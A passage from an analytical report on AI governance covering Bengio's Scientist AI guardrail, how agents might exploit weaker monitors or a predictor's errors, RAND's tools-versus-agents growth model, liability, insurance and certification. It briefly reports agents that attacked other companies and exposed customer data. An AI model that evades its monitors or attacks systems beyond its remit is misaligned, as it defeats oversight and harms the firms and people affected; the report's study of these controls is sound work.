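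Wiblin suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the computing cost, since someone has to train two models, and Bengio called this roughly right. That is a tax of about 100% by Leike's measure, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 20% for its own monitoring. The figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's is a running cost, while a training cost can be spread over every customer. Bengio also thinks a guardrail may need less computing power than an agent because it only has to predict harm, but he warns that an agent may find loopholes in a weaker monitor. An ordinary monitor as large as the agent would also double the cost, so a developer who already wants one would pay little extra for an honest one.

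### Can the predictor become an agent and keep its guarantees?

For a long time the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that customers want agents. In the 2026 interview Bengio said that the predictor can be turned into an agent. A program would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then take the action with the highest probability. Evaluating every action would be slow, so developers would also train the network to propose good actions directly. Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees can be reused for this agent.

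If he is right, the hospital would be choosing between two agents rather than between a tool and an agent, and neither agent would need a pharmacist to sign its orders.

The obvious criticism is that asking a predictor the same question about thousands of actions recreates the goal-seeking that its designers tried to avoid. The program that compares the answers pursues a goal, and its search favors actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose the predictor rates one dangerous action as safe and highly effective for every 10,000 actions it assesses. Someone who asks about ten actions has a 0.1% chance of encountering such an error. A program that searches through 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one, if the errors are independent, and it will choose that action if nothing else scores higher. This also weakens the argument that R is small, because even if a predictor is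 unlikely to make many errors that fit together, a search program can collect scattered errors and combine them into a plan.

Bengio replies that the system can reject any action for which its confidence interval is too wide. He adds that because the same network both proposes and judges actions, its developers can train it not to exploit areas where its judgement is uncertain. He concedes that any imperfect guardrail would eventually fail against a fully hostile agent trained separately. The two measures should catch errors where the network is uncertain, but not errors it makes with confidence.

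The claim that the agent would keep its guarantees is also still unproven. The published theorem applies only if no training signal favours a network because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. Training a network to propose actions that will probably achieve a user's goal seems to break this condition, so the agent needs a proof of its own. The July paper excludes agents, and LawZero describes them as current research. In April, Bengio thought the agent might take "more years than months".

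The agent would also have to do without ordinary reinforcement learning, which Bengio considers too dangerous for building superintelligence. It would instead learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Such records are plentiful, and existing agents could keep producing them. But an agent that learns only from records may know little about strategies nobody has tried, as AlphaGo did before it played against itself. Bengio answers that a good causal model can predict the results of untried actions. This seems more likely to work where the rules are known than in a negotiation with an unfamiliar supplier.

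### Scale, money and time

The method may not work at full scale. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm. The dataset contains many facts about mathematics and programming but almost nothing except claims about psychology or politics, so the network has to generalize the factual form from the first kind of subject to the second. If it cannot, Bengio expects it to give uncertain predictions rather than wrong ones, which is safer but hard to sell. When asked in 2025 which part might prove hardest, he said that the meaning of the network's hidden statements might drift from what the words mean to people.

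A predictor that only studies existing data may also be unable to tell causation from correlation. If hospitals that order early have fewer shortages, early ordering may prevent shortages, or good management may cause both. An agent can test this by ordering early at random and comparing the results. Scientist AI can learn from other people's recorded experiments, but where there are none, it can only report that both explanations fit the data.

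Wiblin also reports the criticism that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero's resources have grown but remain small. It had raised US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (roughly US$200 million) from Canada and Germany. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

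Wiblin put the leading companies' combined spending on data centres and training at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the total is only US$200 billion, the whole government commitment is about a thousandth of it. Bengio expects a full-scale model trained from scratch to cost billions. He thinks hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, which he hopes will persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest.

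A halt would remove most of the objection about timing. LawZero could run its comparisons, improve contextualization and look for a proof about agents while the frontier stood still or moved slowly. Companies would also have more attention to give to a different method, and Bengio thinks they lack attention more than money. Cost would be a smaller obstacle during the halt, but it would return afterwards because Scientist AI would need a new full-scale training run for each generation of agents it had to match. Bengio points out that it can use the same network designs as ordinary models, so it would benefit from many of its rivals' improvements, though not those to reinforcement learning. A halt by itself would not stop a search program from exploiting the predictor's errors, or eliminate the computation needed for the extra evaluations.

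Some halts would prevent the decisive test. The MIRI draft, for example, would limit training to 10²⁴ operations, even for safe designs. By the usual rule, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²³ operations. LawZero's small comparison would just fit under the limit, but a full-scale Scientist AI would have to wait until the halt ended. Its developers would then be training it for the first time while competing with companies that already had working agents.

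## How large is the economic gap between tools and agents?

If neither Scientist AI nor a verified agent is ready when a halt ends, a government that keeps unrestricted agents illegal will have to rely mainly on tools. The more this reduces output, the harder it will be to keep the ban. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated this loss by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045, one with agents and one with tools. On average, the economy with agents ended up about 3.6 times as large. The typical result was well below that average, and much of the gap between the two economies follows from the model's assumptions about what tools and agents can do.

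### The RAND model

Sytsma's two economies are deliberate extremes. In one, AI only helps people. In the other, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, can multiply, and are safe. Both start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology. In slightly simplified notation, yearly output Y is:

Tools: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agents: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is capital (machines and buildings), H is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes every worker more productive. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. The exponent α, set at 0.35, determines how strongly output depends on capital. If agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, output would rise by about 57% (a factor of 2^0.65).

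The number of agents is N = χC, where C is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents each unit can run. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper, because agents start helping to make more agents. An exponent η, between 0.1 and 1, sets the strength of this effect. By 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. If η is 1, each unit of hardware also runs about 26 times as many agents, so a dollar pays for about 670 times as many agents as in 2025. The human population, by contrast, grows by less than 1% a year.

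Technology improves through research:

Yearly increase in A = λ × R^β × A^φ

R is research effort. Sytsma chose λ so that productivity at first grows by 0.9% a year, and set β at 1, so that twice the effort yields twice the new ideas. The exponent φ, which starts at 0.45, describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Sytsma uses φ differently in the printed equation and the surrounding text, but on either reading a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. With tools, R = (1 + ψₜ) × S, where S is the number of human researchers and ψₜ is the boost that each gets from AI. With agents, R = S + ψₐ × M, where M is the number of agents doing research and ψₐ is each one's productivity relative to a person's.

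| | Tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI's direct contribution to output | None | Each agent does the work of 1 to 10 people (ω) |
| AI's contribution to research | Adds 0.1 to 0.9 of a researcher to each human one (ψₜ) | Each research agent counts as 1 to 20 people (ψₐ) |
| What limits growth | The number of people | Computing power, with 0.3% to 10% of output invested in it each year |

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI parameters, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of values drawn from the ranges.

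### A few booms and a smaller typical gap

| Economy | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045, compared with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

The study rounds its headline ratio to "nearly four times" in one place and "three times" in another, but the difference between the average and median runs matters more. The median gap in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, which over 20 years makes the agent economy about 1.65 times as large as the tool economy. The average ratio is more than twice that because a few runs end with output several orders of magnitude higher. A government that chose tools over agents would give up about 40% of its potential output in 2045 at the median ratio, and more than 70% at the average ratio.

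In 2% of the runs, the tool economy grew slightly faster. Sytsma attributes these cases to inefficient agents and too little computing power. The research equations probably also contribute, because they leave out the boost from tools for human researchers in the agent economy, who in reality could keep using them.

The size of the gap depends most on χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware, then on how much the economy invests in hardware and how good agents are at research. The values for all three are close to guesses. For instance, the appendix cites an estimate of the human brain's computing power that implies about four agents per unit, roughly 400 times the highest χ in the simulations.

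Sytsma also reports a threshold in research. Where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth was only slightly faster than with tools. Where they made up over 90%, the gap reached 25 percentage points a year or more by 2045 (15 or 30 in other passages). According to Sytsma, this is because new ideas get harder to find, and only a huge research force can offset that. If so, a country that let agents do half of its research would gain little. But the threshold comes partly from measuring agents as a share. A share of 50% means one agent per human researcher, 90% means nine, and 99.9% means 999, so the top group includes economies with far more agents than the others. Those economies also had the most computing power, which gave them more workers as well as more researchers.

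The study estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with a range from 20% to 380%. This estimate moves all later growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same formula gives nearly 20% of GDP for an economy that grows by 1.8% a year with no takeoff. Agents therefore account for closer to 40% in the median case, which is still a large cost for each year of a halt.

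### What the assumptions do to tools

The tool economy gains so little because tools affect output only by helping researchers. A tool that adds the equivalent of half a researcher for each human one initially raises technology growth from 0.9% to 1.35% a year, and output growth by about 0.3 percentage points. As ideas get harder to find, the gain in output growth shrinks towards the 0.2 points in the results. After 20 years, the tool economy is only 3% larger than it would have been without further AI.

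The model counts only a tool's help to researchers, so it assigns no value to a hospital adviser that drafts orders. Yet a tool that made all workers 20% more productive would raise output by about 13% even with no new capital, four times what Sytsma's tool economy gains in two decades. Sytsma cites tests of AI assistance that found gains of 14% to 60% on various tasks, but the study applies them only to research.

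The model also sets a strict cap on research tools, with the best tool making a researcher 1.9 times as productive as one without it. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast tool would give the same gain if people still had to do the tasks that previously took 53% of their time. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 is already at about that level, with a roughly twofold speedup on well-defined tasks, although the uncertainty is wide and some of the AI involved was working as an agent. Tools in 2045 should be able to do better.

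By contrast, the model assumes that each agent is, from the start, at least as productive as an average person at every kind of work, including nursing and plumbing, and can replace people completely. Sytsma acknowledges that current AI may fall short of this, and that growth would be much slower if work turned out to require both agents and people. The model also leaves out unemployment, political backlash, electricity shortages and alignment failures. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits of agents.

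The economic gap could be larger than the study's average, because some of its assumptions are unfavorable to agents. Even at the highest η, the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run grows by only 18% a year. The estimate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith uses implies that this number could nearly triple each year. If that pace continued after a halt, cheap agents would arrive much sooner than in most of the simulations.

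### Work that agents cannot speed up

The assumption that agents can replace people in every job matters most. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from the opposite view, that an economy consists of many tasks which cannot easily stand in for one another. The slowest tasks then hold back the rest, and the two economists call these "weak links". Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP and does them with infinite productivity. Output rises by a factor of:

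(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. At 0 tasks cannot replace each other at all, and from 1 upwards no task is essential. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume for illustration that half of this, a third of GDP, pays for tasks people could do remotely on a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in all of those tasks would raise output by only 18%. The gain is 50% if σ is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75, so the choice of σ affects the result more than most details of the AI do.

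Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, this simulation looks the same whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people still have to do some essential task.

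A law that requires a person to approve what AI proposes creates such a task. The slow simulation suggests that the law might reduce output only slightly for decades. The loss would appear earlier than the 75 years suggest, however, because the law would reserve more than 3% of the work for people. In the fast simulation, the law would eventually prevent almost all of the possible growth. Weak links therefore make the case for agents weaker in the early years after a halt and stronger once the approvals are among the last slow steps left.

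Most forecasters expect an outcome closer to the slow case. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates that AI will add from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In a survey from late 2025 and early 2026, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist, AI expert, skilled forecaster and member of the public each expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with official long-run forecasts of 1.7%.

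In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists it surveyed gave a 14% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario they expected growth of 3.5%, which would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. The survey's slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, resembles a tools-only world, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). But the scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, whereas a ban on agents would restrict what capable AI may do. The answers also predate most of the progress of 2026. They are useful mainly for showing that economists already consider a gap of 25% by mid-century large. RAND's typical run exceeds that gap by 2045.

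### How much risk would the growth justify?

Sytsma estimates how valuable the safety of a tools-only economy would have to be to make up for the lost output. The required value is 2.8 times 2025 GDP for a planner with little aversion to uncertainty, and 1.2 times for one with a strong aversion. The more averse planner requires less safety value because the benefits of agents are so uncertain. If the growth gap continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

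Sytsma points out that these sums look small beside a catastrophe that could kill everyone. But the sums measure only output. A planner at the less cautious end who cared only about output would accept a roughly 10% chance of losing all of it in exchange for agents. To decide how much risk is worth taking, the planner also has to put a value on people's lives.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this with a simple rule. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each further year of using advanced AI adds *g* to consumption but carries a probability δ of human extinction. If people value a year of life at *v* times their yearly consumption, the AI is worth using as long as:

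δ × *v* ≤ *g*

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. AI that adds 10% a year is then worth a 1% yearly risk of extinction, but not a 2% risk.

Under the same rule, RAND's mean gap of 3.8 percentage points would justify a yearly extinction risk of at most 0.63%, and its median gap of 2.6 points at most 0.43%. These limits fall as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more. How quickly the limits fall depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with γ. If γ is 2, *v* rises to 13 once consumption has doubled, and the mean gap then justifies a risk of at most 0.29% a year.

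Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a permanent improvement:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, so the amount of growth in RAND's explosive runs hardly matters. Longer lives justify far more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. This is the best economic argument for agents, but it applies only to medical progress that tools could not deliver. Jones compares advanced AI with no advanced AI and does not consider tools. If narrow systems like AlphaFold could achieve most of the medical gains, the results in the last column would mainly support using tools.

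Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add the possibility of waiting to see whether a technology is dangerous. In their model, a new technology raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that adopt it can never go back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the safer the technology looks, so it is best to adopt it gradually, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would happen after 20 years on average and do damage worth one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth.

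If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for more caution because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Waiting also sacrifices less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. The RAND result is usually read the opposite way, with a larger gap as a stronger reason to hurry. Faster growth favors caution only if the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few industries adopt the technology. If people can discover how agents fail only by using them, a ban also delays the evidence that would justify lifting it.

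Weak links affect the risks as well as the gains. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if slow tasks hold back an economy, damage to a single essential part of it, such as the financial system, can be very costly. An agent that is superhuman at software could do such damage long before agents can do everything else, so the harm might come well before the growth.

### What would a state or firm gain by leaving?

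A country that left a tools-only agreement would keep most of the extra growth but share the danger with everyone. Suppose it has 5% of the world's people and all countries are equally rich. By Jones's rule, with RAND's mean gap, its citizens would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.63% a year. For the world as a whole, the acceptable risk is about 0.03% a year, because only one person in twenty benefits. The country could therefore act in its citizens' interests and still take about twenty times the risk that is acceptable for the world.

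The RAND model contains only one economy, so it cannot show how much of the growth would stay in the country that used agents. Other countries could buy what the agents made and copy some of their discoveries without using agents themselves. Their losses would then be smaller than the gap between the two simulated economies, and they would have less reason to adopt agents.

In most of the RAND runs, the agent economy takes 10 to 15 years to pull well ahead of the tool economy, which is longer than most governments stay in office. Growth alone might therefore not persuade a leader to break an agreement in its first years. Fear of a rival is a more immediate pressure. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country can pause alone for only about 12 months before a follower overtakes it.

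The national gap is a poor guide to what a single firm would gain. A hospital that lets an agent place its 1,000 daily orders saves the 17 hours a day that pharmacists spend signing them, worth about £180,000 a year at £30 an hour. It does not become 3.6 times as productive. Much of the growth in the RAND model comes from new ideas, which spread to other firms, so the firm that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit.

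A firm can also gain from using agents when society gains little. If a trading firm's agents react a millisecond before its rivals' tools, the profit comes largely from the rivals. Once one firm has switched to agents, the others lose money by waiting, even if the market works no better. The same can happen in sales and advertising, and firms in all these fields would press for permission to use agents whatever the effect on national output.

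The firm's costs also differ from society's. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes how an organisation should decide how much autonomy to give its agents, by weighing the value of the work against computing costs, expected losses from failures and the time people spend on supervision. A hospital following this advice would count a shortage on its own wards as a loss, but would have no reason to count the shortages it caused elsewhere by buying up the supply.

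In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early only because they don't bear all the damage a disaster would do. A tax on its use could correct this. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth four times an industry's output, and firms would bear half of it. With the other numbers from the slower-growth example, the tax would have to start at about 70% of the industry's output. Few governments would impose such a tax while firms abroad could use agents without paying it.

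## Where might buyers choose the safer system without a ban?

Even without a tax, some buyers lose so much when a system fails that they would pay extra for a safer one. Liability law and insurance can increase the number of such buyers by making the firms that buy or sell a system pay for more of the damage it does.

### The buyer's condition

Let V be what a system is worth to its buyer each year, C its price, *p* the yearly chance of a serious failure and L the harm a failure does. The buyer bears a share *s* of that harm, and other people bear the rest. The buyer does best with the safer system if:

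V(safe) − C(safe) − *s* × *p*(safe) × L > V(agent) − C(agent) − *s* × *p*(agent) × L

Suppose the general agent is worth 100 a year to the hospital and costs 10, with a 2% annual chance of a failure that does 2,000 of harm. The verified system is worth only 80 because it refuses some orders, and verification raises its cost to 15, but its annual chance of the same failure is 0.1%. Ignoring failures, the agent's net value is 90 and the verified system's is 65. Expected harm is 40 a year for the agent and 2 for the verified system, so the hospital chooses the verified system only if *s*, the share of the harm it bears, exceeds 25/38, or about 0.66. A hospital that bears half the harm picks the agent, which is worth 70 to it compared with 64 for the verified system, even though the verified system has the higher net value when all the harm is counted, at 63 compared with 50.

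Small changes to the example move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Share of the harm the buyer must bear to choose the safe system |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Clear specification: the safe system is worth 95 and costs 12 | 18% |
| Cheap mistakes: a failure does 200 of harm | Never chosen |
| Monitored agent: it costs 12 and its risk falls to 0.5% | Never chosen |
| Clear specification and monitored agent | 63% |

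The monitored agent is the most serious competitor. Its 20% extra cost matches OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring, though nobody knows whether such monitoring removes three quarters of the risk. In the example, monitoring only has to bring the risk below 1.25% for the agent to win at any *s*. On these figures, the agent is then also better for society, so making the buyer pay for more of the harm would not and should not change the decision.

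Buyers also need to know *p*. A seller needs about 3,000 hospital-years without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. An agent that changes every few months will never build up such a record. A proof can provide a figure for *p* before the first sale, which is a commercial advantage if the buyer trusts the world model used in the proof.

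### Where the condition is likely to hold

Chips are probably the best existing market for guarantees. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million to deal with Pentium processors that sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel bore much of the cost, and division has an exact specification that a design can be checked against. Chipmakers have since made formal verification a routine part of design, though no law requires it.

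| Field | What a failure costs | How clear the specification is | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A recall of millions of units | Exact for arithmetic and logic | The manufacturer |
| Cryptography | Exposed data for every user | Exact for the protocol | Users |
| Aircraft | Deaths and a grounded fleet | Good for flight controls, worse for rare situations | Passengers, and firms through liability |
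| Medical devices | Injury or death | Good for dose limits, poor for how patients respond | Patients, and firms through liability |
| Power grids | A regional blackout | Good for physical limits, poor for demand | Mostly customers |
| Office work | Usually little, and people can undo it | Vague | The employer |
| Research | Wasted time, rarely a dangerous discovery | Often unknown in advance | Funders, or the public |
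| Persuasion | Deceived customers or voters | Disputed | The people persuaded |

A safe system could plausibly win in the first five fields, but in several of them it would need legal support because the buyer does not bear most of the harm. Office work fails the condition because mistakes do too little harm to outweigh the agent's extra value, no matter who bears that harm. In persuasion, the buyer may even profit from what a safety specification would forbid.

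The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose vary in the same way. One system would divide a data centre's computing among customers, under a specification that covers business contracts, legal limits on computing and the separation of customers' data. It could sell without a ban, because the operator would lose business after a breach and engineers designed most of what the world model has to describe. Another would screen orders for synthetic DNA and reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. A firm that missed such a sequence might bear almost none of the harm from an epidemic, and its screening system needs a model of how molecular structure causes disease. A third would design interventions to stabilise the climate, and it would have almost no private buyers.

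Clear goals help AI agents too. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer cares about dozens of things that are hard to explain to an agent. They expect people to delegate sooner where preferences are simple. Where developers can easily write a safety specification, customers may therefore also find it easy to tell an unverified agent what to do. Shahidi and colleagues add that people will use agents that make somewhat worse decisions if the agents save them enough effort. Much office work involves decisions for which that tradeoff makes sense.

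### What buyers did in 2025 and 2026

Firms are buying agents quickly. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026) reports that the research company Gartner expects spending on agents inside business software to rise from $208 billion in 2026 to $381 billion in 2027. That would exceed spending on chatbots and assistants, the category closest to tools, which Gartner expects to peak at $268 billion in 2027 and fall 24% by 2030. Not all of the spending on agents reflects a deliberate choice, because agent features often arrive in an update to software that a firm already owns.

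Firms are more cautious about what they let agents do. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Consumers seem to have a similar preference. A Gartner survey found that they want AI to help them shop but not to decide what they buy. These surveys are some evidence of demand for tools, but a firm that supervises its agent can drop the supervision later without buying anything new.

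Many buyers have already had problems with AI agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, nearly two thirds reported a security incident involving AI agents within the past year, according to The Paypers. Data exposure was the most common consequence. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, surveyed more than 2,500 senior decision-makers and found that about three quarters had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. The share was 81% among firms with mature governance, perhaps because they notice more failures. Customer Experience Dive reports that nearly a third named exposed customer data as the leading cause, while 16% could not work out what had gone wrong.

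Few of these firms seem to have given up on agents. In the same survey, 88% expected to have agents in full production within a year, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, and Agent Pulse reports that 98% were increasing their investment in AI. But 84% of their AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. The cost of that labour is part of the cost of using an agent, so a verified system that avoided it would be more competitive than its price alone suggests.

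Cancelled AI projects are weaker evidence of demand for safety than they look, because a project without a clear purpose would fail even with a verified system. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. Gartner expects firms to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by late 2027, and *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) gives both unclear returns and weak risk controls as reasons.

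Gartner's spending forecasts changed little after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's two pauses fell between the July and October editions, yet Gartner's forecast for 2027 spending on agent software dropped by less than 1%. Its forecast for spending on securing AI did not change, though Software Strategies Blog notes that Gartner may not have revisited it. By the blog's calculation, firms will spend $80 on agent software in 2027 for every dollar they spend on securing AI.

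Buyers might choose the safer system without a ban if incidents became more costly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that long-run success depends on the benefit left after accident costs, so a late adopter that handles risk better can overtake an early one. Jackson illustrates this with a latecomer whose incident costs are 5% lower than the leader's. If AI brings each firm benefits of 100 a year and incidents cost the leader 95, the leader keeps 5 a year and the latecomer keeps 9.75. The latecomer then catches up after about ten years, even if it started five years late. If incidents cost the leader only 20, catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson describes the costs so far as relatively modest, which puts today's market closer to the second case. Firms can also lower their incident costs with backups and quick recovery while keeping their agents.

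### Insurance

Insurance can raise or lower *s*. If the hospital's ordinary policy covers AI failures at the same premium whichever system it uses, the hospital has almost no financial reason to choose the safer one. This was the usual arrangement until recently. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that standard policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". If an insurer excludes AI, the hospital bears the losses itself. If the insurer instead prices the AI risk, it charges the hospital for that risk in advance. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be 40 a year for the agent and 2 for the verified system.

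In January 2026 the organisation that drafts American insurers' standard liability forms introduced optional clauses that remove cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley had already written a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, according to Carrier Management (2026). LaPorte reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve, and a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management expects some to hold back because customers may go elsewhere.

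These exclusions raise *s*, but they apply whether or not a system has a guarantee. The standard clause defines generative AI as a trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code. Both the hospital's adviser and a verified system that uses a language model to propose orders would fall under that definition. A proof would help its owner much more if insurers restored cover for systems that have one.

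By contrast, most cyber insurers have clarified that existing policies still apply after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But some may not count a loss as a cyber loss if there is no attacker, such as when a hospital gives an agent access to its network and the agent makes a costly decision while working as designed. Insurers also have few past claims from which to calculate premiums. A quantitative guarantee would give them a starting figure for the risk, but they may prefer to monitor the agent. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. If that works, monitored agents would be easier to buy,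 and buyers would have less reason to choose a verified system.

### Aguirre's liability proposal

Aguirre would put the pressure on developers and the companies that host their models, not on users, but it would still affect the hospital through the price. If the hospital in the example bears 30% of the harm and the developer doesn't have to pay for the rest, the agent's net value to the hospital is 78, compared with 64.4 for the verified system. If the developer must pay the other 70%, it has to add 28 to the agent's price, which reduces the agent's net value to 50. The verified system's developer would add at most 1.4, leaving that system worth at least 63.

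Each feature of the proposal blocks a way to avoid paying. Liability is strict because it would be hard to prove who was at fault when nobody fully understands the system. It is also joint and several, so a victim can claim the whole sum from any responsible firm. If the newcomer that sold the agent has assets of only 500, it can pay only a quarter of a loss of 2,000. Its cloud provider may be able to pay the rest, which gives the provider a reason to check the agent first. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

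Tools do not automatically escape strict liability. Aguirre counts a system as passive if it remains nearly unable to carry out complex tasks alone even after modest modification. A short script can turn many chat models into agents, so the hospital's adviser might fail this test if it runs on a general model. A narrow forecasting program would pass. The rule therefore favours tools that are hard to convert into agents, but ordinary buyers have little reason to demand that property.

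### Harm that no firm can pay for

All of this works only for harm that someone can pay for. Suppose an agent adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, about a year of world output. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm, even if it is legally liable for all of it. No court could award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

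Insurance cannot make up for the lack of a ban. The whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal, and insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations. A hospital that chose the verified system would also still be exposed to harm from other organisations' AI agents.

Aguirre accepts this limit and writes that preventing large-scale risk to the public will take regulation. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to pass strict certification. Dalrymple and colleagues want something similar for AI. Society would set a maximum rate for accidents of each size, and developers would show that their systems stay within it. A certificate can also raise *s* for smaller harms. Insurers can require one for cover, and a court may find it negligent to use an uncertified system when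 a certified one was available.

The objection is that compulsory certification is itself a lasting restriction. If hospitals may buy only certified systems, the safer system has not won by competing. Certification by sector is still much narrower than a general ban, since an uncertified agent could still do office work. A health service could also demand a guarantee in its own contracts and leave private clinics free to choose. But even liability works only while it stays in force. In the example where the hospital bears 30% of the harm, it would go back to the agent as soon as the developer no longer had to pay for the rest.

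## Would agents have to stay restricted for good?

A government that uses liability rules and compulsory certification to hold agents back has to decide how long to keep them. One argument leads to the answer "permanently":

1. Unrestricted agents are so dangerous that nobody should build them.
2. Agents do some valuable work better or more cheaply than guaranteed-safe and tool AI can.
3. If the law allows agents, somebody will therefore build them.
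4. Governments must therefore keep the limits for as long as agents are both dangerous and more useful than the alternatives.

Restrictions could still be needed even if agents were better at only some tasks. Trading firms would still want agents even if every hospital preferred a verified system. Restrictions could also be needed even if few developers would build dangerous agents. If 20 governments and companies were able to build one, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 88%.

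The argument implies that the limits could end if agents became safe or safe systems caught up, but that an end date fixed in advance would be right only by luck. Four positions on the question differ in which part of the argument they dispute, if any. One draws on the models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

| | What they dispute | When the limits could end |
|---|---|---|
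| Aguirre | That people would lose much without agents | After strong safety guarantees and a global discussion |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nothing | Once people with enhanced intelligence have made AI safe |
| Carlsmith | That governments could keep the limits for long enough | In stages, as developers show that each step is safe |
| Bostrom | That the danger justifies long limits | Usually within a few years |

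### Keep the limits, or use them to buy time?

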